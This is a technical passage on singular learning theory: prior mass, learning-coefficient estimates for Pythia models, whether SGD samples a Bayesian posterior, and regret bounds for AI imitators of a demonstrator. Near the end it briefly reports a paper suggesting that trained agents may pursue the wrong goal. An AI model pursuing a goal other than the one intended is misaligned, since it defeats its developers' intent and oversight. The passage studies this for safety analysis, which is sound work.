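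Valle Pérez and colleagues used this method to calculate the prior probability that a random network labels a whole training set correctly. *Computing the Information Content of Trained Neural Networks* (2021) uses the term "information content" for the negative logarithm of this probability. It equals the total log loss of a mixture of deterministic networks on those labels, so it already includes the constant. Valle Pérez and colleagues report it as a PAC-Bayes bound on the test error, which we can convert back into nats. For a convolutional network and 10,000 digit images sorted into two classes, the bound was 13.4%, or about 1,400 nats, compared with 6,931 nats for random guessing. For the color photographs in CIFAR-10, the bound was 48.5%, or about 6,600 nats, only slightly better than guessing.

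These figures depend on an approximation, because no simple formula gives the probability that thousands of correlated Gaussian variables all have the right signs. The paper uses expectation propagation, which appears to overestimate probabilities and so could make the error bound too small. The bound also depends on the chosen variances. Using the variance measured in trained weights, about a tenth of the paper's usual choice, raised the bound above 50%.

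### Counting parameters level by level

The Wang–Landau algorithm, from statistical physics, can measure regions that random draws would almost never hit. *Density of states in neural networks* (2024) describes how to apply it to a network. The algorithm walks randomly through parameter space and estimates the volume at each level of loss, favouring moves to levels with a small estimated volume. Each visit raises the estimate for the current level by a fixed factor, which pushes the walk towards levels it has visited less. Once it has visited all levels about equally often, it continues with a smaller factor to refine the estimates.

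*Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) used the algorithm on a small, fully connected network and a dataset of spirals. Among the parameters with no training errors, those with very high test accuracy took up most of the volume, and this accuracy increased with depth. Overfitted solutions existed but took up far less volume. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) does the same for networks with binary weights, where the volume at each level is the number of weight settings. Unlike rays from one anchor, the walk can include every copy of a solution. But it isn't guaranteed to underestimate the share of good parameters, and would overstate it if it missed a large high-loss region.

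### A model with known masses

None of these methods shows how the true mass in a large network varies between demonstrators. *A Layered Simplex Architecture for Large Alphabets*, by Feder and colleagues, describes a simpler model in which we can work this out from theory. The demonstrator chooses each action independently from d possible actions, with fixed probabilities. To draw a policy from the prior, we give each action L independent random numbers from an exponential distribution, multiply them together, and divide each action's product by the sum of all the products. With one layer (L = 1), all probability vectors are equally likely. With more layers, a few actions tend to get most of the probability. The imitator averages over values of L from zero up to a limit that grows with ln d.

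Feder and colleagues prove that if a demonstrator chooses with equal probability among k of d actions, ln(1/V(ε)) equals, to leading order, the logarithm of the number of ways to choose k actions out of d. This holds for any fixed ε as d grows and k/d goes to zero.

A short calculation that is not in the paper gives the learning coefficient of the same demonstrator. Each of the d − k unused actions must have a probability of order ε, which adds 1 to λ, and each of the k − 1 free proportions among the used actions adds ½. Extra layers change only the logarithmic factors, so λ = d − k + (k−1)/2 at every positive depth. For d = 10,000 the two quantities compare as follows.

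| Actions used, k | ln(1/V(ε)) in nats, leading term | λ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.2 | 9,999 |
| 10 | 77 | 9,994.5 |
| 100 | 557 | 9,949.5 |

Between the first and last rows, the mass falls by about 240 orders of magnitude. The coefficient λ changes by only half a percent, and in the wrong direction, since the demonstrator with the largest mass has the highest λ. The two columns describe different limits, with the mass measured at a fixed tolerance for a large number of actions and λ defined for fixed d as ε goes to zero.

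Depth also changes the prior mass without changing the local learning coefficient. At a tolerance of ln 2 nats, the demonstrator who always chooses one action has a mass of 2⁻⁹⁹⁹⁹ under the one-layer prior, which is a negative log mass of 6,931 nats. Under the mixture of depths, the leading term of the negative log mass is 9.2 nats. The coefficient is 9,999 in both cases.

Feder and colleagues can also compute the mixture's probability for any history from a one-dimensional integral, and they estimate regret by averaging over sampled histories. In one test, the demonstrator chose among a million actions, and the probability of the i-th most common was proportional to 1/i³. After 1,000 observations, the regret was 7,874 nats with one layer and 159 nats at the best depth they tested. Averaging over all 139 depths adds at most 4.9 nats to the regret at the best depth. Since this demonstrator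 gives every action a positive probability, the model is regular there and λ is about 500,000 at every positive depth, which makes λ ln n about 3.5 million nats at n = 1,000.

Regret can grow faster than ln n in this model. Feder and colleagues prove that it grows as √n times a logarithmic factor if the number of possible actions increases fast enough with the data and the i-th action has probability proportional to 1/i². No predictor that treats all actions alike can improve on the leading term. The model has no context or hidden units, so these numbers don't carry over to neural networks. They do show that prior mass can differ enormously in ways the learning coefficient doesn't capture.

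### Mass or exponent?

The regret bound depends on the mass, but the estimators of λ are better tested and have convergence theorems. The ray method has only its one-sided guarantee, which doesn't limit how far an estimate can fall below the true mass. In the ellipsoid example, an estimate 850 orders of magnitude too low would still satisfy the guarantee.

We can also combine an estimate of the mass at one tolerance with a value for λ, which describes how the mass changes with tolerance. For Pythia, we can start from ln(1/V) = 830 million nats at ε = 0.01 and assume that the measured slope of d/2, or 15.5 million, continues to smaller ε. For 100 billion tokens, the best tolerance is then 0.00016 and the bound is about 910 million nats, of which λ ln n accounts for 393 million and the constant for 517 million.

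If the slope were 1 million, the bound would fall to 838 million nats. A 15-fold error in the coefficient would therefore change the bound by 8% if the mass at 0.01 stayed the same. A better estimate of that mass could improve the bound much more, since the rays may have missed most of it.

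## Coefficients measured in trained language models

Nobody knows the true learning coefficient of a large language model, so researchers can only check an estimate indirectly. Urdshals and colleagues, who also proved the theorem on two-part codes, ran the most extensive check. They estimated the local learning coefficient of the Pythia models, which are open language models with public checkpoints from throughout training, and compared the estimates with how much compression each checkpoint could withstand.

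### Estimates for Pythia

The models in the study have between 14 million and 6.9 billion parameters. All were trained on the same text, a collection called the Pile, in the same order. Urdshals and colleagues used checkpoints from step 2,000 to step 90,000 and left out later ones because the original training runs seemed unstable.

Four chains of the RMSProp version of SGLD were run at each checkpoint on passages of 2,048 tokens, with nβ = 30 and γ = 300. Each chain had 200 steps for models below a billion parameters and 100 for larger ones. The step size fell from 10⁻³ for the smallest model to 3 × 10⁻⁶ for the largest. One estimate for the largest model took about 3.5 hours on an H200 data-center GPU.

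The estimates were in the hundreds, and in the models above 70 million parameters they rose smoothly during training.

The value nβ = 30 is far from what the usual choice of β = 1/ln n gives for a large dataset. That choice gives nβ = 30 for about 150 observations and nβ = 48 million for a billion. Urdshals and colleagues found it too unstable to use. A tempered posterior with nβ = 30 gives the data about as much weight as 30 observations would have. Since they average the loss over tokens, that means 30 tokens, or 1.5% of one passage.

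### The compression test

Quantization restricts each parameter to a small set of evenly spaced values. Urdshals and colleagues clip all parameters to a common range, round each one to the nearest allowed value, and choose the range that gives the lowest loss. They then find the smallest number of values that keeps the increase in loss within 0.5 nats per token, which is larger for checkpoints that are harder to compress.

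For each model, the required number of levels rose linearly with the estimated coefficient over many checkpoints, with R² (the share of variation the line accounts for) of at least 0.98. These fits cover only the part of training where the relation was linear. Other tolerances gave similar curves, but the relation was weaker for other forms of compression.

| Form of compression | As the estimated coefficient rises |
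|---|---|
| Quantization with the best range | Required levels rise linearly over many checkpoints |
| Quantization with the range set by the largest parameter | Required levels rise, but less linearly |
| Replacing weight matrices with products of smaller ones | Required size mostly rises, but levels off late in training for the largest model |
| Noise proportional to each parameter | Tolerated noise mostly falls |
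| Noise of the same size for every parameter | No simple pattern |
| Removing attention heads and retraining | Curves too irregular to compare |

The quantization result is evidence that the estimates put the checkpoints of one model in a meaningful order. However, the estimates and the required number of levels both rise during training, so any other quantity that rises steadily would also correlate with the number of levels. Plotting the levels against the training step gives a curve similar to the one obtained by plotting them against the estimates.

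Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, found a similar correlation that almost disappeared over short intervals. They studied how Pythia-1B learns to close brackets, using all 154 public checkpoints, and ran SGLD separately on each of its 144 components (attention heads and feed-forward blocks). For the median component, the SGLD result correlated at 0.75 with how well the network encoded the distance to the last open bracket. The correlation was 0.60 after they removed the steady trend over training, and 0.05 for changes between neighbouring checkpoints.

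The compression test also provides little evidence about absolute values, because its linear fit confirms the direction of the predicted relation but not its size. The informal argument behind the test predicts that each parameter needs (λ/d) log₂(1/ε) bits. For ε = 0.5 and λ = 300, this is 0.00002 bits per parameter for the smallest model and 0.00000004 for the largest, but the quantization scheme uses at least one bit per parameter.

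Comparisons between models are also doubtful because the step size varies with model size. Urdshals and colleagues mainly compare checkpoints of the same model with the same sampler settings, hypothesizing that this keeps temperature from distorting the comparison.

### A bound for a language model

If we take an estimate of 300 at face value, λ ln n for a billion tokens is 300 · 20.7, or about 6,200 nats. Replacing λ with half the parameter count of the largest model gives 71 billion nats. That is useless as a bound, because even an imitator that gives every token in Pythia's vocabulary of about 50,000 the same probability has a regret of at most 10.8 billion nats.

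It is hard to believe that learning a language takes only 6,200 nats, or 1.1 kilobytes, of information. A short calculation, which is not in the paper, gives a lower bound on the true coefficient. It assumes that the demonstrator behaves exactly like the trained network. Any parameters that match the demonstrator must at least produce each token with the right overall frequency, because the KL divergence averaged over contexts is never smaller than the divergence between the overall frequencies. Pythia has a separate output vector for each token, so small changes to these vectors can shift the frequencies independently. Each of the roughly 50,000 free frequencies adds ½ to λ, so λ must be at least about 25,000.

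| Value of λ | λ ln n for a billion tokens, in nats | Nats per token |
|---|---|---|
| 300, the size of the estimates | 6,200 | 0.000006 |
| 25,000, from token frequencies alone | 520,000 | 0.0005 |
| 3.45 billion, half the parameter count | 71 billion | 71 |

A coefficient much larger than 25,000 could still give a useful bound. For example, with λ = 480,000 the λ ln n term is only 0.01 nats per token. But this term leaves out the constant C, and Scherlis and Belrose's estimate of 830 million nats for a small Pythia model suggests that C may be far larger.

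If the demonstrators are the people who wrote the text, the bound also contains the term nK(θ*), because no Pythia model reproduces those writers exactly. If the model's predictions were worse than the writers' own probabilities by 0.1 nats per token, this term would be 100 million nats after a billion tokens, about 16,000 times the 6,200 nats from λ ln n.

Urdshals and colleagues themselves consider estimates in the hundreds unrealistic for models with up to billions of parameters. They also warn that the estimates change with temperature and that the convergence theorems for SGLD do not cover all neural networks.

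### Temperature as resolution

The low value of nβ may explain much of the gap between 300 and 25,000. Thirty tokens of evidence give almost no information about the frequency of a word that occurs once in 10,000 tokens. The posterior therefore barely constrains the parameters that control this frequency, and they add almost nothing to the estimate.

Chen and Murfet (2025) develop this idea mathematically in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*. They put the probability of each continuation after each context into a matrix, then use singular value decomposition to split the matrix into patterns called modes, ordered by strength. In the Pile, one strong mode links words such as "Additionally" and "Similarly" to a following comma. Another links "in order" and "in response" to a following "to". Rare patterns produce weak modes, and dropping these gives a simplified distribution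 of text.

Their main theorem compares SGLD estimates for the original and simplified distributions. Suppose that, wherever the chains go, switching between the two distributions changes the gradient of the loss by less than A and the loss itself by less than B. With a constant step size and enough data, the two estimates then differ, with high probability, by little more than

nβQA / (γ/(nβ) − M) + 2nβB.

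Q limits how steep the loss is, and M limits how fast its gradient changes. Chen and Murfet used nβ = 10 and γ = 300 for the 6.9-billion-parameter model. With those values and Q = M = 10, the limit is 5A + 20B. Doubling nβ raises it to 40A + 40B, so weak modes can affect the estimate more. Chen and Murfet therefore describe the inverse temperature as a resolution dial.

The estimate can therefore miss rare behavior when used for imitation. Suppose a demonstrator acts unusually once in a million steps, and ignoring this changes the network's log loss on those steps by 10 nats. Then B is about 0.00001, and its term in the limit is 0.0002 at nβ = 10. If A is also small, the estimate is nearly the same with or without the unusual behavior. Over a billion actions, the behavior occurs about a thousand times, so an imitator that never learned it could incur 10,000 nats of extra log loss.

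The theorem requires M to be below γ/(nβ), which is 30 for Chen and Murfet's settings and 10 for those of Urdshals and colleagues. Chen and Murfet could not find measurements of M for large transformers, but they cite an estimate of 150 for the largest curvature in an image classifier with 270,000 parameters. If the condition does hold, the localizing Gaussian is stronger than the loss in every direction. For a quadratic loss, each direction then adds less than ¼ to the estimate instead of the correct ½.

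The definition of the local coefficient requires a local minimum of the loss, but a language model in mid-training is probably not at one. Chen and Murfet also use the simplified distribution to address this problem. They suggest that the model may be close to a minimum of the loss on the patterns it has already learned, though they do not claim to have settled the question.

If a checkpoint is not at a minimum, the slope of the loss can distort the estimate. Cai calculates that, for an exactly linear loss with gradient g, the standard estimator returns −(nβ)²‖g‖²/γ. With nβ = 30 and γ = 300 this is −3‖g‖², so a gradient of norm 1 would lower the estimate by 3 and one of norm 10 would lower it by 300.

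### How far the chains move

The estimator multiplies the average rise in loss by nβ, so an estimate of 300 at nβ = 30 implies an average rise of 10 nats per token. Since choosing tokens uniformly at random gives a loss of 10.8 nats, the sampled networks would predict text about as badly as random guessing, or worse. Even an estimate of 100 implies a rise of 3.3 nats, far above the compression test's limit of 0.5 nats. When the sampled networks are this far from the trained network, the rise in loss is weak evidence about the geometry near the trained network.

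Ji and colleagues measured this problem in Pythia-1B. At the final checkpoint, the network's loss on closing brackets was 1.38 nats. With nβ = 1.77 and a weak localizing Gaussian, the average loss along the SGLD chains was 10.56 nats. When they removed the loss gradient, so that the chains followed almost pure noise, the average was 11.59 nats, so most of the rise in loss came from the noise.

They then tried the standard settings of a public software library, with nβ = 636 and γ = 100. None of the 48 chains ended in the region where the network's predictions stayed nearly the same. At the smaller of two step sizes, the chains typically moved the weights by about three times their usual size. The gradient also trained the network on the sampling data, and its loss there fell below the starting value, which made at least 21 of the 24 estimates negative. Keeping the chains close enough required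 γ of about 700,000, at which the loss had almost no influence on where they went.

These chains used a simpler sampler and a different task, so their failure does not show what happened in the study by Urdshals and colleagues. But the 10-nat rise suggests that the chains in that study also left the region around the trained network.

As an alternative to SGLD, Ji and colleagues computed the curvature of the loss for every component at every checkpoint. They used it to calculate what the estimator would return at any temperature if the loss were quadratic. The estimate should level off at the true coefficient as nβ grows, but it kept rising, about fourfold for each tenfold increase in nβ over part of the range and faster at higher values.

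A bound for a particular n does not need this plateau, since the estimate near β = 1/ln n can describe the regret at that n better than the limiting value does. For a billion tokens, however, nβ would have to rise to 48 million from 30. If the estimate for a whole model also grew fourfold with each tenfold increase in nβ, which nobody has tested, it would rise from 300 to 1.6 million. The term λ ln n would then be 34 million nats, or 0.03 nats per token. That bound would still be useful if the constant were moderate, but λ ln n would be more than 5,000 times the value based on the original estimate.

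The choice of units for the weights can reverse how the estimates rank checkpoints. At small nβ, the estimate is proportional to the total curvature of the loss. For the feed-forward block in layer 11, Ji and colleagues found that half of this total fell from 1.07 to 0.16 over training when they measured weight changes relative to the final size of the weights. It rose from 0.03 to 0.16 when they used the size of the weights at each checkpoint instead. The true coefficient λ does not depend on units, so a trend in the estimates may not reflect a trend in λ.

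### The data behind an estimate

A learning coefficient depends on both the network and the distribution of data. Ji and colleagues estimated it for all 144 components at the final checkpoint, first on artificial strings of brackets and then on brackets in natural text. The two rankings of the components had a correlation of only 0.61. The estimate for the eight attention heads in the first layer, taken together, was 3.90 on the artificial strings and 0.91 on natural text.

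The Pythia estimates come from the Pile, so they are not coefficients for any particular demonstrator's policy. If the demonstrator is an agent who answers customers in English, parameters that matter only for Japanese text can vary freely, which lowers the coefficient. The agent may also follow rules that rarely appear in the Pile, and the parameters needed for those rules would raise it. Estimating the coefficient for this demonstrator requires a network that imitates the agent well, histories the agent produced, and a loss that counts only the agent's actions.

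The theory behind the Pythia study treats passages as independent observations and has a similar limit. Urdshals and colleagues say it does not yet explain abilities gained through fine-tuning or reinforcement learning and is too weak to describe long answers to a prompt. Whether the leading terms would still hold in those settings is an open question.

*Patterning in Practice* (2026) uses the dependence on data. It studies reward models, which learn to predict which of two answers people prefer, and measures how averages over the posterior respond when the mix of preference data shifts. These responses, called susceptibilities, could show which data affect a network's geometry, but they are not values of λ and cannot replace it in the regret bound. Ji and colleagues report that the paper covers a model with 9 billion parameters, more than any Pythia model in the compression study.

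## Whether a bound for a Bayesian mixture says anything about one trained network

The regret bound applies to a Bayes mixture, which averages the predictions of all parameter settings and learns from every action. A deployed imitator is usually one setting that gradient descent found, and it often stops learning when training ends. To extend the bound to such an imitator, we have to replace the mixture with a single draw from the posterior, replace that draw with the result of training, and then let the network act on histories it has created itself.

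### One draw from the posterior

Replacing the mixture with one draw from the posterior doesn't change the average risk. Suppose we draw θ and let it act for N steps. If the mixture updates on its own actions as though the demonstrator had chosen them, each sequence of actions has the same probability under the mixture as it does averaged over draws. So if the mixture would cause an accident with probability 1 in 1,000, so would a random draw. But this risk may come entirely from policies with a total posterior weight of 1 in 1,000 that always cause the accident. A developer who runs a million copies of one draw would then get either no accidents or a million.

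Replacing the mixture with one random draw from the posterior makes the expected log loss worse, because the average loss of the draws is never less than the loss of their averaged prediction. In a regular model with d parameters, the mixture's expected excess loss on the next action is about d/(2n), and a random draw has twice that. In a singular model, Watanabe's theory gives λ/n for the mixture and (λ + ν)/n for the draw. The coefficient ν is called the singular fluctuation, and λ does not determine it.

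The draw's loss is sometimes unbounded. The imitator whose prior contains only deterministic policies predicts a fair coin perfectly as a mixture, but each draw assigns probability zero to one of the two outcomes at every toss. A small regret for the mixture therefore does not bound the draw's loss without further conditions, such as those in Wang and Yang's theorem.

Freezing the imitator also adds loss. With λ = 100 and a million actions observed, a mixture that keeps learning loses another λ ln 2 ≈ 69 nats over the next million, a frozen mixture loses about 100, and a frozen draw from a regular posterior loses about 200. Once the imitator is frozen, its loss grows in proportion to the length of deployment instead of its logarithm.

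### Gradient descent as a sampler

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) updates the parameters with the gradient of the loss on a small random batch of data. According to *A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs* (2026), SGD differs from Langevin dynamics, which samples the posterior, only in its noise. Langevin noise is independent and Gaussian, while SGD's noise has a structure that depends on the data.

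*A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) shows that SGD would behave like Langevin dynamics if its noise were equally strong in all directions and did not change during training. This condition fails, for example, when a network trained with squared loss fits every example exactly. Every batch then has zero gradient, so SGD stops, while Langevin dynamics keeps moving along the set of solutions.

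*Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) analyzes SGD with a constant step size, which moves to an optimum and then bounces around it. With suitable settings, its long-run distribution approximates the posterior near that optimum. In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) object that this analysis requires quadratic minima, which neural networks generally lack.

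### A million trained networks

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared the labelings that training produces with those drawn from a Bayesian posterior. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell odd from even handwritten digits, using 10,000 images and stopping once it made no training errors. They then recorded how it labeled 100 other images, and repeated the training and labeling a million times from random starting points. They also drew a million labelings from the posterior of an infinitely wide network, which they could sample as a Gaussian process.

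There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible labelings of 100 images. The same few tens of them accounted for 90% of the probability among both the trained networks and the posterior draws. For these common labelings, the probabilities in the two samples typically agreed to within a factor of ten. The average error was 1.9% for the trained networks and 1.6% for the posterior draws. The probabilities were also strongly correlated for other optimizers, for images of clothing and for film reviews.

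The two samples matched less closely on rare labelings. Labelings that appeared in both samples made up 99.96% of the posterior draws but only 97.7% of the trained networks. About 23,000 trained networks produced labelings that no posterior draw did, compared with about 400 draws whose labelings no trained network produced. Two networks that label these 100 images identically may still differ on others.

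*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* argues that the infinite-width approximation doesn't directly apply to practical networks. It also describes two studies of finite networks that reached opposite conclusions. Peleg and Hein (2024) drew random parameters until the network fit up to 32 training examples, and the resulting networks generalized worse than trained ones. Yang and colleagues (2026) used more data and found that, in many cases, typical low-loss parameters generalized about as well as those found by SGD, or better.

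To test sizes in between, *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* used the Wang–Landau algorithm on networks with binary weights. The table shows accuracy on new digit images for a network with about 76,000 weights. The typical random network is the most common kind among networks with no training errors.

| Training images | Typical random network | Gradient descent on all data at once | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
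| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |

The advantage of gradient descent also mostly shrank with more data in the other networks and on images of clothing. But for a deeper network on digits, the gap to full-batch gradient descent grew from 8.3 to 12.6 points between 300 and 600 images. These datasets are too small to show whether the gap would eventually close.

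In at least one setting, random networks that fit the data provably generalize differently from networks trained by gradient descent. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, study networks that reconstruct a low-rank matrix from a few linear measurements. They prove that as the layers get wider, a random network that fits the measurements eventually does no better on the rest of the matrix than one drawn without looking at the data. With linear layers, this happens because the entries of a product of very wide random matrices are nearly independent, so the measurements give almost no information about the unmeasured part. Earlier theorems show that gradient descent generalizes well on such problems. Greater depth improves the random network's generalization, which becomes perfect in the limit with linear layers and a normalized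 prior.

In the binary-weight networks, trained networks did better on average than a typical random draw, so an upper bound on the error of that draw would also have held for the average trained network. But in the comparison by Mingard and colleagues, the trained networks had a slightly higher average error than the posterior draws, so a bound for a posterior draw does not automatically hold for the trained networks.

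### Pentagons and hexagons

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) studies a model in which the posterior and SGD favor different solutions. The network compresses six inputs, only one of which is nonzero at a time, into two dimensions and reconstructs them. It represents each input by an arrow in the plane, and in many of its solutions the arrows point to the corners of a regular polygon. A pentagon, which ignores one input, has λ = 7 and a squared error of 0.069, while a hexagon, which uses all six, has λ = 8.5 and a squared error of 0.048.

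The free energy formula predicts that the posterior puts more weight on the simpler pentagon when data are scarce and switches to the hexagon at about 600 observations. Chen and colleagues sampled the posterior for ten datasets at each size and found the switch between 600 and 700.

They then trained the network with SGD on 1,000 observations, starting either near a four-sided solution or at one of 400 posterior samples. The loss stayed on plateaus that matched the known solutions, and when it dropped to the next plateau, the estimated LLC rose. But they never saw SGD move from the pentagon to the hexagon, even though the formula favours the hexagon at this sample size. They suggest that the move may be possible but unlikely at each step.

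This matters a great deal for a regret bound. Under the model's Gaussian noise, the pentagon's log loss is about 0.01 nats per observation higher than the hexagon's. Over a million observations, a network stuck at the pentagon would accumulate about 10,000 nats more loss than one at the hexagon, while λ ln n for the hexagon is 117 nats.

Chen and colleagues propose the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, that each transition during training corresponds to a transition in the posterior as n grows. A bound for trained networks would need the converse, which they don't propose. Their check of the hypothesis was inconclusive for two of the transitions they saw.

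### Grokking

In grokking, a network fits its training data early, predicts new data poorly for a long time, and then improves abruptly. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, interpret this as a move from a memorizing solution to a generalizing one with a lower coefficient. Because the dataset size n is fixed throughout, they separate the question of which solution the posterior prefers from when SGD moves between them.

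Their networks learn to add two numbers modulo a prime p. With p = 53, 1,024 hidden units and 100 random starting points, the estimated LLC peaked and then fell, while accuracy on new data increased sharply and training accuracy hardly changed. The estimates used only training data. The total curvature of the loss also peaked and fell, but it rose again after the networks had generalized, while the LLC kept falling.

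The paper's exact formulas support this interpretation less clearly. With K hidden units, the coefficient is between p(2p−1)/2 and pK/2 for the memorizing solution, and K(3p−1)/2 for a generic solution late in training. In this experiment, the memorizing value is between 2,783 and 27,136 and the late value is 80,896, the opposite of the expected order. The formulas are not directly comparable, because the memorizing one treats the first layer as fixed and omits its parameters. The late value is also lower if the trained network effectively uses fewer distinct units, but the network would have to use at most 343 for the late value to fall below 27,136.

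Cullen and colleagues say that a complete theoretical connection between the posterior and SGD remains an open problem. Grokking also shows that a network can have almost no training error and still predict poorly, as it would if a developer stopped training before its predictions improved.

### Theories of training that contain the coefficient

*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, 2026) describes a mechanism that could move training towards lower local learning coefficients. The paper analyses Langevin dynamics that starts at a zero-loss solution, with a learning rate small enough to keep it close to the set of such solutions.

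For the loss θ₁⁴θ₂², the solutions form two crossing lines. Away from the crossing, the local coefficient is ¼ along θ₁ = 0 and ½ along θ₂ = 0. The low-loss valley around θ₂ = 0 has width proportional to 1/θ₁², so it widens towards the crossing. Random motion carries the parameters towards the wider part, as though by a force proportional to 2/|θ₁|. When they reach the crossing, they move onto the line with coefficient ¼ and stay there. For the loss θ₁²θ₂², both lines have coefficient ½, and the parameters stop at the crossing, where the multiplicity is 2.

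Larsson derives a candidate for this limiting motion for any analytic loss but does not prove that the dynamics converge to it. The derivation requires noise that is equally strong in all directions, unlike the noise in ordinary SGD, and an analytic loss, which excludes ReLU networks. The motion also stays within a connected set of solutions, so it cannot reach solutions with a lower coefficient in a separate set, although the posterior can concentrate there.

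Hennick and De Baerdemacker have a theory of ordinary SGD, which they model late in training as diffusion through a porous material. In a region where λ is constant, they find that the long-run probability of θ is proportional to exp(−L(θ)/D), where L is the average loss and

D = ξ^(2 − 2λ/s).

Here ξ is the length scale of the description, and s measures how quickly SGD spreads through the region. The result is a tempered posterior whose temperature depends on λ. The derivation assumes large batches, nearly equal diffusion in all directions and a steady state, which SGD may never reach.

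To test this, Hennick and De Baerdemacker trained many small networks on a two-dimensional toy dataset and grouped the solutions into clusters. SGD favoured one cluster more than SGLD did. After they applied their correction with ξ = 0.5, the KL divergence between the two distributions was only 0.009 nats. But they chose ξ by comparing the theory with the observed SGD distribution, so the close match is partly a result of fitting.

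They also report that the movement of the weights closely follows the predicted power law in several language and image models. This is weak evidence for the role of λ, because they find s by fitting the exponent s/(2λ), and any other value of λ would fit equally well with a different s.

### How close is close enough?

Estimated coefficients can be useful for studying how networks develop, even if their absolute values are wrong, because they tracked changes in both the polygon and grokking experiments. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) describes a current approach that treats the neighbourhood of each checkpoint as a separate Bayesian model and samples around the checkpoint's parameters. This avoids assuming that SGD samples the whole posterior.

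A worst-case guarantee would need the probability that training produces a policy in any given set to be at most some fixed multiple of that set's posterior probability. If that multiple were ten, a behavior that appears in one posterior draw in a billion would appear in at most one training run in 100 million. Mingard and colleagues found agreement within roughly a factor of ten, but only for common labelings, and a million runs are too few to measure frequencies of one in a billion.

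A small average difference is not enough either. Suppose the policies from 99.1% of training runs were distributed exactly as the posterior, and the other 0.9% of runs produced harmful policies with zero posterior probability. The KL divergence from the posterior to the distribution of trained networks would then be 0.009 nats.

Another, more direct test of a single frozen network is to measure its log loss on new actions by the demonstrator. This needs no prior and no theory of training, but it does need enough test data to include the rare situations that matter, and the demonstrator must encounter those situations.

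### When the network creates its own histories

A low loss on the demonstrator's histories limits what one fixed network can do when it acts. Let D be the network's total expected excess log loss on those histories. If the environment responds to the network as it does to the demonstrator, Pinsker's inequality implies that the probability of any event under the network differs from its probability under the demonstrator by at most √(D/2).

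The frozen draw in the earlier example, with λ = 100 in a regular model, has an excess loss of about 0.0002 nats per action. Over 100 actions, D is 0.02, so event probabilities differ by at most 0.1. Over 10,000 actions, D is 2 and the bound rises to 1, which any two probabilities satisfy. The guarantee also fails if the environment changes, for example if a gust of wind pushes the careful driver's car out of its lane.

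*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* extends the free energy formula to data that depend on the policy. It defines the regret G(θ) as the best achievable expected reward minus the expected reward under θ. To estimate G(θ) from trajectories produced by other policies, the paper multiplies each trajectory's contribution by the ratio of its probability under θ to its probability under the policy that produced it. The environment's probabilities cancel in this ratio. The generalized posterior weights θ by its prior density times exp(−nβGₙ(θ)), where Gₙ is the estimate of G from n trajectories.

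The paper proves that the posterior weight near a solution θ₀ has the same form as before, exp(−nβGₙ(θ₀)) · n^(−λ) · (ln n)^(m−1), up to a bounded factor. The main assumption is that no possible trajectory earns more than the optimal expected reward from its starting state. This holds in a deterministic environment if the model contains an optimal policy, but fails in many games of chance, where a lucky player can beat the optimal average.

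The theorem describes the posterior, not a trained agent. The researchers predict by analogy that SGD should move in stages from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret. To test this, they trained a network to move to a goal in a small grid. In 60% of episodes the goal could be anywhere, and in the rest it was in the top-left corner. The agent first moved up or left at random, then headed for the corner, passing through the goal where possible, and finally learned to go straight to the goal. Across 25 runs, the estimated LLC averaged 28, 126 and 329 in these three phases.

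If we treat these estimates as the true coefficients, the formula predicts that the posterior will prefer the corner policy until n/ln n reaches the difference in λ divided by the difference in regret. With a regret difference of 0.01, that happens at about 250,000 trajectories. The paper suggests that a similar preference for simple policies could explain why some trained agents pursue the wrong goal, but it leaves the relation between this posterior and SGD as an open problem.

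Applying the theorem to an imitator would require a reward, which demonstrations alone don't supply, and data that cover what the imitator might do. If θ gives each action in a 100-step trajectory a probability of 0.9 and the demonstrator gave each 0.5, the ratio of the two trajectory probabilities is 1.8¹⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10²⁵, so a few trajectories can dominate the estimate. If the demonstrator never takes an action that θ would take, the ratio is undefined, and more demonstrations do not help.
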